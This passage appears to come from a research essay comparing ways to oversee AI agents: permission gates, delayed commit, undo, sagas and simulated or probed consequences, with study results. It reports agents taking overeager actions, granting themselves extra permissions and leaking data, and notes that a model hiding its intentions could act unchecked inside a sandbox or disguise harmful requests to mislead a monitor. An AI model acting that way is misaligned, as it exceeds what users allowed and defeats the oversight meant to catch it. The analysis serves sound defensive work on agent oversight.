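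To measure this directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

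The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, or 143 times in all. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap makes the difference even starker:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with the length of the session.

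The testers may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own work, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic, which sells the product, did not report how often the gate blocked safe commands in this experiment, so the results cover only one side of the trade-off. Even so, more careful users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the gate.

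Other research makes this fall in attention plausible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning when it keeps reappearing and monitor automation less closely when they have other work. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had stopped reading permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may only be habit. This matters for auto mode's errors about consent, because a classifier that infers permission from an earlier click may be relying on one the user made without thinking.

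Even an attentive user may struggle to judge a prompt, because it usually shows a command without explaining its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt did not give the user enough information to make a real decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

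Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Among active users of the command-line version, 43% had created rules that let any program in a language such as Python run without a permission prompt. Without an automated gate, these users would often have no gate at all. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every command, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

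### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of gate in real use. It took May and June sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was, using a ten-point scale, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

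Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the difference appeared at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of 25,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published percentages, that would be 63 serious cases per 100,000 manual sessions and 96 per 100,000 in auto mode, which reverses the order. These session counts are invented, but without the real ones nobody can rule out a reversal.

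Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production system might prefer manual approval because the work is dangerous, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. The experiment with testers avoids this problem because both gates were tested on the same commands.

Both comparisons are between an automated gate and human gates, and neither measures how much harm after-the-fact review would have prevented. Measuring that would require giving a reviewer the full record of the same sessions and the power to repair what had gone wrong, then counting the harm that remained. Anthropic's grading of finished sessions was a form of after-the-fact review, but its purpose was to measure the harm.

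### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's gate for Codex, Auto-review, examines a much smaller share of actions. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted space where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without network access. A separate agent reviews an action only when Codex asks to go outside the sandbox. This agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the request.

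*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

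| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and edits in the project folder | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Everyday actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

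The rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the two gates. OpenAI also measured Auto-review's refusal rate on requests that users had approved. If users approve requests without reading them, some of those refusals may have been correct.

A sandbox limits the damage an unreviewed action can do, which leaves the gate with less to check. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that actions inside the sandbox still need to be judged. A model that was hiding its intentions could do harm there, where Auto-review doesn't check, or make a harmful request to leave the sandbox look innocent. Their testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They recommend separate monitoring for deliberate deception, including by examining the model's reasoning.

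Auto-review sometimes approves actions that it has rated as poorly authorised. Yang and colleagues gave it 84 out-of-scope actions along with a statement of the limits, and in one run it rated 76 of them as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated as high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation referred to things like reversibility or small scale. Yang and colleagues count the 16 approvals as errors, which is correct if the gate is meant to enforce the user's limits, but approving an easily undone action is more defensible if the gate is meant to prevent lasting harm.

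### How early a judge raises the alarm

If violations are often visible from the prefix and the proposed action, a good judge should be able to flag them on time. The Early Intervention Rate can be used to test this. The guardrail of 847 text-matching rules scored no better on it than random timing. The benchmark that introduced the metric also gives results for a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which was given each step before it would have run and nothing that came later.

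This judge caught 95% of the runs with violations in a test set of 216 runs, half of which contained a violation. Its developers had not used these runs to design it. In 89% of the runs it caught, it flagged the first bad step or one of the next three. It also flagged 5.6% of the clean runs.

Two more measures help explain the difference between the judges. The intervention gap is the number of steps from the first bad step to the alarm, and it is negative if the alarm came too soon. The text-matching rules averaged −5, so they typically raised the alarm on harmless steps before anything had gone wrong. The language model averaged −0.4, with a median of zero. The second measure is how much of the bad part of a run an alarm would have prevented, as a share of its tokens (the small units of text that models process). For the language model this was 91%, excluding alarms that came too soon.

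The judge's timing varied with the type of violation. In the runs it caught, the judge was on time for every destructive action, but for only 78% of data leaks and 72% of cases where the agent gave itself extra permissions. The result for destructive actions gives gating some support, since destruction is often the hardest harm to reverse. But leaks are usually irreversible too, and the judge was too early or too late for 22% of the leaks it caught.

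The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its Early Intervention Rate was 0.59, and it flagged 36% of the clean runs, though the benchmark's developers consider those runs unusually hard for it. When they allowed a delay of only one step instead of three, the Early Intervention Rate fell to 0.34. A gate has to meet an even stricter standard, because an alarm even one step late comes after the first bad action has run.

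All these runs were synthetic, written by language models that were told to break a rule at a chosen step, so each bad run goes wrong at a definite point. Real runs can lack such a point. In the example of the copied customer table, only the later steps show whether the copy was the start of a leak.

### Damage that later checks can miss

*Look Before You Leap* describes what it calls silent failures, in which an action takes effect in the wrong way without producing an error. It uses them to challenge the case for judging finished work, which depends on that work showing what went wrong.

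Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before it makes the edit, someone adds a line near the top, moving everything below down by one. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In a test with 640 edits to real Python files, a one-line shift caused edits located by line number to silently corrupt the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced and required an exact match never silently corrupted the file. If the code had changed, they failed with an error, and the agent could try again.

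The proposed remedy is a quick automatic check before the action runs. For edits, the check looks for the quoted code and refuses the edit if the match is weak or if two places match almost equally well. It let through one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the edits to files that had changed. A looser method applied 98% of them but made silent errors 2.3% of the time.

For shell commands, the check tests whether the program exists, whether the command is well formed and whether the program accepts the options. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The first two tests alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Once the check has stored a program's list of options, it typically takes less than 3 milliseconds and needs no language model.

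A check that uses so few resources is worth running before almost any action. The case for it is strongest against automatic recovery, because a system that restores old files when it detects an error will do nothing if no error appears. The case is weaker against a reviewer who compares the file before and after the edit, since that reviewer would see the overwritten lines. *Look Before You Leap* suggests that such a reviewer might miss a subtly wrong edit, but does not test this.

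These checks also cover only whether an agent can carry out an action as written. A valid command to delete the wrong database would pass, so the gate would still need a judge to check actions against what the user wanted. It is also unclear how often silent failures occur in practice. The errors in the tests were artificial, and a small sample of 42 commands and 9 edits from a real Claude model contained no invalid ones.

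## The case for holding actions back until they can be reviewed together

Programmers already judge work as a whole before it takes effect when they review a pull request before merging it. Some companies now review agents' work the same way. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

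Delayed commit extends this routine beyond code. The agent's actions take effect provisionally and become final only after a review. This is meant to give the reviewer most of the information available after a run while still letting them prevent harm, as a gate does.

### One run with delayed commit

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its suppliers for the goods that arrived this month. The agent works on a copy of the accounts database, and the surrounding software puts each payment in a queue instead of sending it to the bank.

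| The agent's action | The output it receives | Effect outside the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 7 | Payment scheduled, and the copied ledger shows the invoice as paid | None |
| File the warehouse's delivery note for invoice 7 | Record saved | None |
| Pay invoice 8 | Payment scheduled | None |
| Search for a delivery note for invoice 8 | Nothing found | None |
| Report that the work is complete | | None |

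The reviewer then receives the request, the record of the run, the two queued payments and a list of differences between the copy and the real database. Invoice 8 has no matching delivery. The reviewer can release the first payment and cancel the second, or discard everything and send the agent back with an explanation. If the reviewer discards the batch, the software deletes the copy and empties the queue, so neither supplier learns that the agent tried to pay.

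A real-time gate would have had to approve or block invoice 8 before the agent looked for the delivery note, unless the gate ran the search itself. An after-the-fact reviewer would have found the mistake only after the payment was made.

Delayed commit, unlike after-the-fact review, keeps the same options open after the evidence arrives, as Good's theorem requires. The provisional record also contains everything available to the gate. An ideal batch reviewer's verdicts are therefore at least as good as an ideal gate's, and they still come in time to prevent the harm.

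Some of the information gap remains, because reviewers can't tell from the provisional record whether the bank will accept the payment or a supplier will complain. Holding actions back also takes time. In the earlier example of merging two customer records, with a 0.2 chance of a wrong merge and a residual harm of 2 hours, an ideal gate lost 0.8 hours on average and after-the-fact review lost 0.4. Suppose a trial merge in a copy reveals the truth, and holding and reviewing each merge takes w hours. Delayed commit then loses w hours every time, so it does better than the gate if w is below 48 minutes and better than later review if w is below 24 minutes. If the chance of a wrong merge is only 0.01, those limits drop to 6 minutes and 72 seconds, so holding back routine actions makes sense only if the review is very quick.

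### Whole plans and single prompts

Delayed commit could also help human reviewers, who would make one decision about a batch instead of answering dozens of prompts. The best-known evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which found that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission prompts. Perhaps people think harder when they can see what the steps are for.

The two figures don't come from a controlled comparison, though, because nobody randomly assigned users to judge plans or prompts. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, whereas a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with. A plan also comes before the work, so users have no results to inspect. Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans would have done harm.

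The number of actions in a plan could even explain the whole difference. If users rejected each action independently 3% of the time, they would object to at least one action in a set of 16 about 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39. Users could therefore reject about 39% of 16-action plans without paying any more attention than usual.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used only single prompts. A fairer test would put the same dangerous command in two versions of a task, showing some testers the actions one at a time and others the finished batch.

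### What a monitor gains by waiting

Long before language models could use tools, computer scientists studied the value of waiting. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that halt a program when its next action would break a policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where no later action can make up for a violation.

More exactly, let σ be a run and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the policy. P is a safety property if

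¬P(σ) ⇒ σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that ¬P(ρ) for every run ρ that begins with σ′

"Never open the payroll file" is a safety property, because once the program has opened the file, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A payment made without a delivery record can still get one before the run ends, so "every payment has a matching delivery record by the end of the run" is not a safety property.

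Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call Schneider's kind of monitor a truncation automaton. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states according to fixed rules, and this one can only accept an action or halt the program. They compare it with an edit automaton, which can also suppress an action, so that it has no effect, and insert actions. An edit automaton can therefore hold an action back by suppressing it, then insert it later if the rest of the run shows that it was legitimate.

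They ask two things of any monitor. It must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run alone if the run already obeys the policy. Here is how the two automata handle the payment rule:

| Agent proposes | Does the run so far obey the rule? | Truncation automaton | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 7 | No | Must halt the run or let the payment go | Holds the payment |
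| File delivery record 7 | Yes | Accepts, if the run is still going | Releases the payment and the record together |
| Pay invoice 8 | No | Must halt the run or let the payment go | Holds the payment |
| Nothing more | No | If it let payment 8 go, the money is gone | Payment 8 never happens |

If the truncation automaton halts at the first payment, it isn't transparent, because it cuts off a run that was about to become legitimate. If it lets payments through, it isn't sound, because the record for invoice 8 never arrives. The edit automaton avoids both errors.

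Gates such as auto mode are a little more flexible than truncation automata, since they can refuse one action and let the agent continue. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, call a monitor with this power a suppression automaton. They prove that it too can enforce only safety properties if the program may issue actions in any order and the monitor must pass each legitimate action as soon as it arrives. An edit automaton can do no better under that timing requirement, so its advantage in the payment example comes from being allowed to delay legitimate actions.

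A company could instead adopt a stricter rule that the delivery record must exist before payment. This is a safety property, which an ordinary gate can enforce. The gate would also block runs that pay first and record the delivery afterwards, but that may not matter much in an accounts department. Holding actions back is more valuable when no sensible order exists, such as when an agent has to change ten linked files and the program works only after all ten have been changed.

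The theory supports delayed commit especially well for tasks that end. Ligatti and colleagues note that if every run is finite, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that a computer can check and that permits doing nothing. At worst, the automaton holds every action until the last one, then releases the longest part of the run that obeys the policy.

This method can fail when a run never ends. Suppose an agent always pays the next invoice before it files the record for the previous one. Each payment eventually gets its record, but there is always one payment still without one. A monitor that waits until every payment has a record will never release anything. In practice, a designer would release each matched pair separately, which means dropping the requirement to preserve the order of actions.

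The phrase "that a computer can check" excludes a lot. A program can match payments to delivery records, but no program can determine with certainty whether a user would have wanted fourteen branches deleted. The theorems show what a judge that never misreads a finished run can do by waiting, so they apply to the information gap and do not address judge shortfall.

### Undo and commit points in GoEx

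Patil and colleagues argue for checking results, and they built their accompanying software, GoEx, around an undo function. Saving the full state after every action would take too much memory and computing, so they propose saving it only at commit points, the boundaries between groups of related actions. A user can then undo a whole group at once. They also want users to be able to require that a task be atomic, meaning that either every step succeeds or the system returns to where it began.

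GoEx offers two methods for databases. The first, versioning, truly delays the commit. It opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database can accept or drop as a unit, and leaves it open until the user decides whether to commit it. The database guarantees that the changes can be undone, but this method has more performance overhead, and other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish.

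The second method, reversal, makes the change at once and has a language model write the command that would undo it. Other people can carry on working, but the undo works only if the model's command is correct. GoEx tests this by running the action and then its reversal in an isolated container. Copying a whole database into the container would take a lot of computing resources, so the model also writes a minimal imitation of the database for the test. A reversal that works there could still fail on the real database, for instance if deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders and the imitation has no orders.

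For web services, GoEx keeps a table of reversals and records whether each one worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get a new reversal wrong the first time. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it. For files, GoEx relies on Git, which programmers use to store successive versions of their work. Git can't track anything outside its own folder, so GoEx confines the agent to that folder.

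### Sagas and compensation

Many tasks involve several companies, and no single database can hold all their changes open. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling such tasks with what they called a saga. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, …, Tₙ, each of which becomes final when it finishes, and pairs each step with a compensating action C₁, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁, working backwards from the last completed step.

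*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to language models that plan and book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The steps are a flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. The system records which bookings depend on which, so that it can work out what to cancel. If the Cologne hotel is full, it can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order, then replan the affected part of the trip.

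A saga offers less protection than delayed commit because each step takes effect immediately. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and nobody else can have the seat while the booking stands. Chang and Geng considered a stricter method called two-phase commit, in which every participant confirms that it can complete its part before any of them goes ahead. They chose sagas because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents stuck waiting for an answer.

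Compensation also depends on knowing what happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios, tests whether agents can recover when something fails partway through. In one type of fault, a payment company charges the customer but its reply gets lost, so the agent receives only a timeout. The agent may charge the customer twice if it tries again, but if it assumes the charge failed and moves on, it leaves a charge that nobody will refund.

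Chang and Geng's tests involved planning, with no real bookings to cancel. In one, a model had to schedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner, then revise the schedule when a flight arrived three hours late. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, left the turkey unattended in the oven, halved the time for the drive from the airport and served dinner after the deadline. OpenAI's o1 kept to the stated limits but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned. SagaLLM addressed these errors by storing the limits outside the conversation, returning everyone to the last saved state, and having separate checkers with short instructions examine the new schedule. The example supports keeping a reliable record for the reviewer, but it is weak evidence about compensation.

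*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested compensation more directly, with mixed results. It added a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation to six models handling simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The average task score rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and business and fell in the other 11, though many of the changes were small. The two models that had done best on airline and retail tasks without compensation did worse with it in all three businesses. In retail, one of their scores fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure how often the agent completed its task, so they suggest that compensation may reduce task completion, but they don't measure how much harm it prevented.

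### Repairing a cloud service in bounded steps

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed results. It describes a group of agents built to repair failures in cloud services. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair in transactions of at most 20 commands. The system records the state of the service before each transaction. If the service is no worse afterwards, the system commits the changes. Otherwise, it calls an undo agent to restore the earlier state.

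It measures how bad things are with a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the service is completely down, μ is infinite.

One of the paper's illustrations shows why judging actions together can be better than judging each one alone. To fix a struggling machine, the agent moves the machine's work elsewhere, which raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. A gate that refused any step that raised severity would have blocked the repair. In another illustration, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

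Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value, because a committed transaction doesn't raise severity and an aborted one returns the service to its earlier state. The proof assumes that the undo is perfect and that only one agent changes the service at a time. To make the first assumption more realistic, the system rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The undo agent works backwards through a list of recorded changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, especially where an application has interacted with outside systems.

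With GPT-4o, a model now well behind the best, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a benchmark called AIOpsLab, while the best competing agent solved 6. They also ran it with parts removed:

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 20 minutes | $0.93 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 14 minutes | $0.88 |

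Retrying helped very little until the system could first clean up after the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between solving three and solving nine is hard to dismiss. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, often by restarting failed components, which cleared the artificial faults. Chen and colleagues warn that real faults may persist after a restart.

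These results show that undo helps an agent finish its work, but not that it helps catch an agent that exceeds its authority. The severity score would not change if the agent read confidential data while repairing the service. STRATUS also runs its commands on the live system, so the rise to 30 is hidden only from the other agents, and a customer trying to use the service at that moment would notice it. For customers, STRATUS works like a very fast after-the-fact review, with residual harm that lasts until the undo finishes.

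### When the outside world has to answer

Delayed commit causes problems when an agent needs a response from someone outside the system. Suppose it emails a supplier for a quote and will place an order if the price is acceptable. If the software holds the email, the supplier won't send a quote. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that a monitor cannot suppress an action if an outside system has to act on it.

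The software then has to release the email early, after a check that can use only the record up to that point. For that action, at least, delayed commit works like a real-time gate. An agent that negotiates with suppliers all day would have very short batches, while an agent that rewrites a report might need only one batch.

Timing causes a similar problem. An order to buy shares may be sensible at ten o'clock but foolish by the time a reviewer releases it at noon. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extends Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A designer of delayed commit must sort an agent's tools in much the same way before deciding what to hold.

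Even when nobody outside needs to reply, the agent needs some output from each action before it can choose its next step. A copied database can supply realistic output, but a queue cannot. If the software holds a flight booking for review, it has no confirmation number to return. If it makes one up, the agent might include that number in a message to the hotel. If the flight later proves to be full, the reviewer will have approved a plan that relied on a booking that was never made.

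The original theory of edit automata avoids this difficulty because it treats a run as a sequence of actions without results. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) analyses monitors that must return a result for every action and shows that they can still enforce more than safety properties. Waiting therefore keeps some of its advantage, but the designer has to find results that the monitor can return safely.

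Mixing provisional and real data can also mislead an agent. Suppose it adds a new customer to the copied database, then searches for that customer through a tool connected to the real one. The search finds nothing, so the agent adds the customer again. To prevent this, every tool that reads the data has to include the agent's provisional changes in its results, which is difficult when the tools belong to different companies.

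### Shared data and long queues

Other people may change the real data while the agent works on its copy. Suppose a shop has ten lamps in stock and an agent provisionally sets aside eight for a large order. Before the review, customers buy five. The reviewer approves the batch using a record that still shows ten lamps, and committing it would leave the shop three short.

The software can lock the stock list while the agent works, but then nobody can buy a lamp until the review is over. STRATUS uses such a lock and keeps the wait short by limiting each transaction to 20 commands. GoEx's versioning can also make other database users wait. Alternatively, the software can let sales continue and check for conflicts just before it commits. The check prevents the overselling, but the agent may have to redo its work, and the reviewer may have to approve it again. Bauer and colleagues left this problem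 out of their theory by modelling only one agent.

Longer batches give the reviewer more context but are also more likely to contain an action that should be rejected. If 1.2% of actions should be rejected, as in the earlier table of error rates, and they occur independently, a batch of 20 has about a 21% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 100 has a 70% chance. Bad actions probably cluster in practice, which would lower both figures, but a reviewer who could only accept or discard whole batches would still throw away a lot of good work.

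To release the good part of a batch, a reviewer must know which later actions relied on the bad ones. In the supplier example, the reviewer could cancel payment 8 without touching payment 7 because neither depended on the other. If the agent had used the remaining balance to decide how much to spend on new stock, cancelling payment 8 would also have changed the balance behind that purchase decision. SagaLLM's record of dependencies could help if it listed the balance as a reason for the purchase. STRATUS currently always returns to the start of the transaction, but Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo.

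## The case for simulating or probing consequences first

Delayed commit works badly when an agent needs a reply from outside, because a supplier can't answer an email that is still in a queue. With lookahead simulation, a model predicts the action's consequences, such as the supplier's reply, and the gate judges the prediction. With a probe, the system queries the real environment, or tries the action somewhere harmless, before the gate decides. Either method can prevent harm, since the real action has not yet run, but only a probe can reveal a fact about the environment that nobody had observed.

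### How lookahead simulation works

When an agent proposes to delete fourteen remote branches, a gate with lookahead simulation takes four steps:

1. The gate sends the prefix pₖ and the proposed action aₖ to a simulator.
2. The simulator predicts the output, written ôₖ. It may go on to predict the agent's later actions and their outputs, and it may start again several times to produce m different continuations.
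3. A scorer gives each continuation a harm score between 0 and 1.
4. The gate combines the scores s₁, …, sₘ, for example by averaging them, and blocks the action if the result is above a threshold t:

ĥ = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m, and the gate blocks aₖ if ĥ > t

In one continuation, the server might confirm the deletion and the agent report that the repository is tidy, while in another, a colleague might ask about a week of missing work.

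Some simulators describe in text what would happen next. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, had a language model imitate tools so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour in agents without connecting them to real accounts. *SafePred* (2026) uses a similar idea in a live guardrail, where a language model predicts an action's consequences and compares them with a written safety policy.

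Other designs estimate risk without writing out what will happen. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts a numerical summary of the run's next state and estimates how dangerous that state is. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the run so far how likely the whole run is to turn out unsafe, without predicting the next state.

### Why a simulation observes nothing new

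Suppose that in projects like this one, a batch of fourteen old branches includes unmerged work 30% of the time. A very good simulator would show lost work in about 30 of every 100 continuations. Running it 10,000 times would bring the average closer to 30%, but it wouldn't show whether these fourteen branches contain unmerged work, because that information is on a server the simulator isn't connected to.

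The simulator computes ôₖ from the prefix, the action, its general knowledge and some random numbers. An ideal judge already makes the best possible use of pₖ and aₖ, including everything that general experience implies about them. Adding ôₖ therefore leaves its loss where it was:

L\*(pₖ, aₖ, ôₖ) = L\*(pₖ, aₖ)

So simulation cannot narrow the information gap, but it can reduce judge shortfall. A real judge may forget that deleting a branch closes its pull requests, and a simulated continuation in which they close can remind the judge. The equation does not hold if the simulator has learned facts about this repository, say from earlier runs, because it then adds real observations, though they may be out of date.

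*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to imitate software environments, acknowledges in its grading instructions that the simulator "has no access to the real environment state". *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) prompts a model to produce realistic outputs with "concrete, specific data". Invented data is fine for training an agent, but a gate that used such a simulator to look up the open pull requests might get a convincing list of ones that don't exist.

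### Looking before deleting

Here is what each method could contribute before the agent deletes the branches:

| Question | Simulation | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| What would the command delete? | A plausible list, or the real one if it is already in the prefix | A dry run lists the fourteen branches and deletes nothing |
| Are there open pull requests? | Perhaps a few | A query to GitHub finds three |
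| Would unmerged work disappear? | A 30% chance | A comparison in a test copy finds the branches with unmerged work |
| Did the user mean the remote branches? | A guess from the wording | Only the user can answer |
| Will a colleague complain? | A guess | Nobody can observe this yet |

Suppose an agent's deletion has a 30% chance of destroying unmerged work. Losing the work would add 10 hours of work, and blocking a harmless deletion would add 1 hour. An ideal gate would block the deletion, because blocking loses 0.7 hours on average and allowing it loses 3. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce that 0.7-hour loss. If a reliable probe can determine whether the work would be lost, the gate can allow the deletion when it is harmless and block it otherwise, losing only the few seconds the probe takes.

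Anthropic has built a probe like this into auto mode. The command "git reset --hard" returns a project's files to their last committed version and discards later edits. Before it runs, the classifier receives the output of "git status", which lists the files with uncommitted changes. If the list is empty, the command has no edits to destroy, but if it contains thirty files, the command could erase an afternoon's work. A simulator could only estimate which case applied, because the command's text is the same in both.

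Auto mode's check of whether a repository is public is also a probe. An upload that is routine in a team's private repository can be a leak in a public one.

Probes have weaknesses. Many services offer no dry run, a test copy may differ from the real system, and the facts can change between the probe and the action, as the lamp shop's stock did. Delayed commit has a slight advantage over a trial in a test copy because the reviewer can release the changes it has held. After a trial, the agent has to run the action again on the real system, where the result may differ.

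### Imagined outcomes against true ones

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested directly whether a model gains anything from its own predictions. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating food or finding a CD. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model scored four possible actions, and planning software worked out which was best. The researchers kept everything else fixed and changed only the note attached to each action:

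| Note attached to each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true next output | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| The true output of a different action | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |

The models clearly used the notes, since true outputs helped them and misplaced ones hurt them, but their own simulations made almost no difference. In one case, Llama-8B stood at a bin containing the CD it needed, and without a simulation it correctly chose to pick up the CD. It then simulated walking to the same bin and predicted that it would find the CD there. This raised the score of the pointless move from 6.82 to 7.47, enough to overtake the right choice. The true output, "Nothing happens", lowered the score to 5.04.

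Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5 points when the stronger Qwen-27B wrote the simulations. Nobody had observed anything new about the game, so the gain looks like a reduction in judge shortfall. It also suggests that a company gains little from having a model simulate for itself if the company could use the stronger model as the judge.

The results over whole games were more favourable to simulation. Qwen-27B completed 81.3% of 134 new games without notes, 90.3% with its own simulations and 88.8% with true outputs. Yet about two thirds of the objects it expected to find were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced two thirds of the gain, so the simulations probably worked largely as reminders. The single-decision results are more relevant to a gate, because it may have only one chance to stop a deletion, while a player who forgets something can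 usually recover on a later turn.

### How DreamGuard forecasts danger

DreamGuard converts the task, the latest output and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small network combines them with a running summary of the earlier steps and predicts the next state. DreamGuard uses that prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the run. It then lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it.

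Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict what follows an action, then trained it to recognise danger. For the build-up score, they gave the step just before the first hazardous one a target of 1, the step before that about 0.51, and the one before that about 0.26. All the training runs came from SafetyDrift, a collection of agent runs, and the researchers set the thresholds on SafetyDrift too. They then tested the system on separate SafetyDrift runs and on three other collections, retraining rival systems on the same data where those systems needed training:

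| Test set | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | TRACES: unsafe runs caught | TRACES: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 36.1% |

The comparison also included Llama Guard 4, PolicyGuard, GuardAgent, AgentDoG and SafePred. DreamGuard had the highest F1 on every benchmark except AgentDojo, where Llama Guard 4 and AgentDoG scored higher.

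The prediction step seems to help. When the researchers scored the current state instead of the predicted one, F1 on ASSE-Security fell from 83% to 76%, and the share of safe runs flagged rose from 10% to 25%. Both versions had the same evidence, so the improvement from prediction is another reduction in judge shortfall.

DreamGuard also did well in a live test of 100 cases, in which a GPT-5.1 agent used mock tools. The safety rate on the 48 unsafe cases rose from 19% without a guardrail to 73% with DreamGuard, while the agent's success rate on the 52 harmless cases fell from 94% to 90%. But TS-Guard, which checks each step without forecasting, had the same 90% success rate on harmless cases and a safety rate of 67%, a difference of only three cases from DreamGuard.

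### The cases behind the 96.3%

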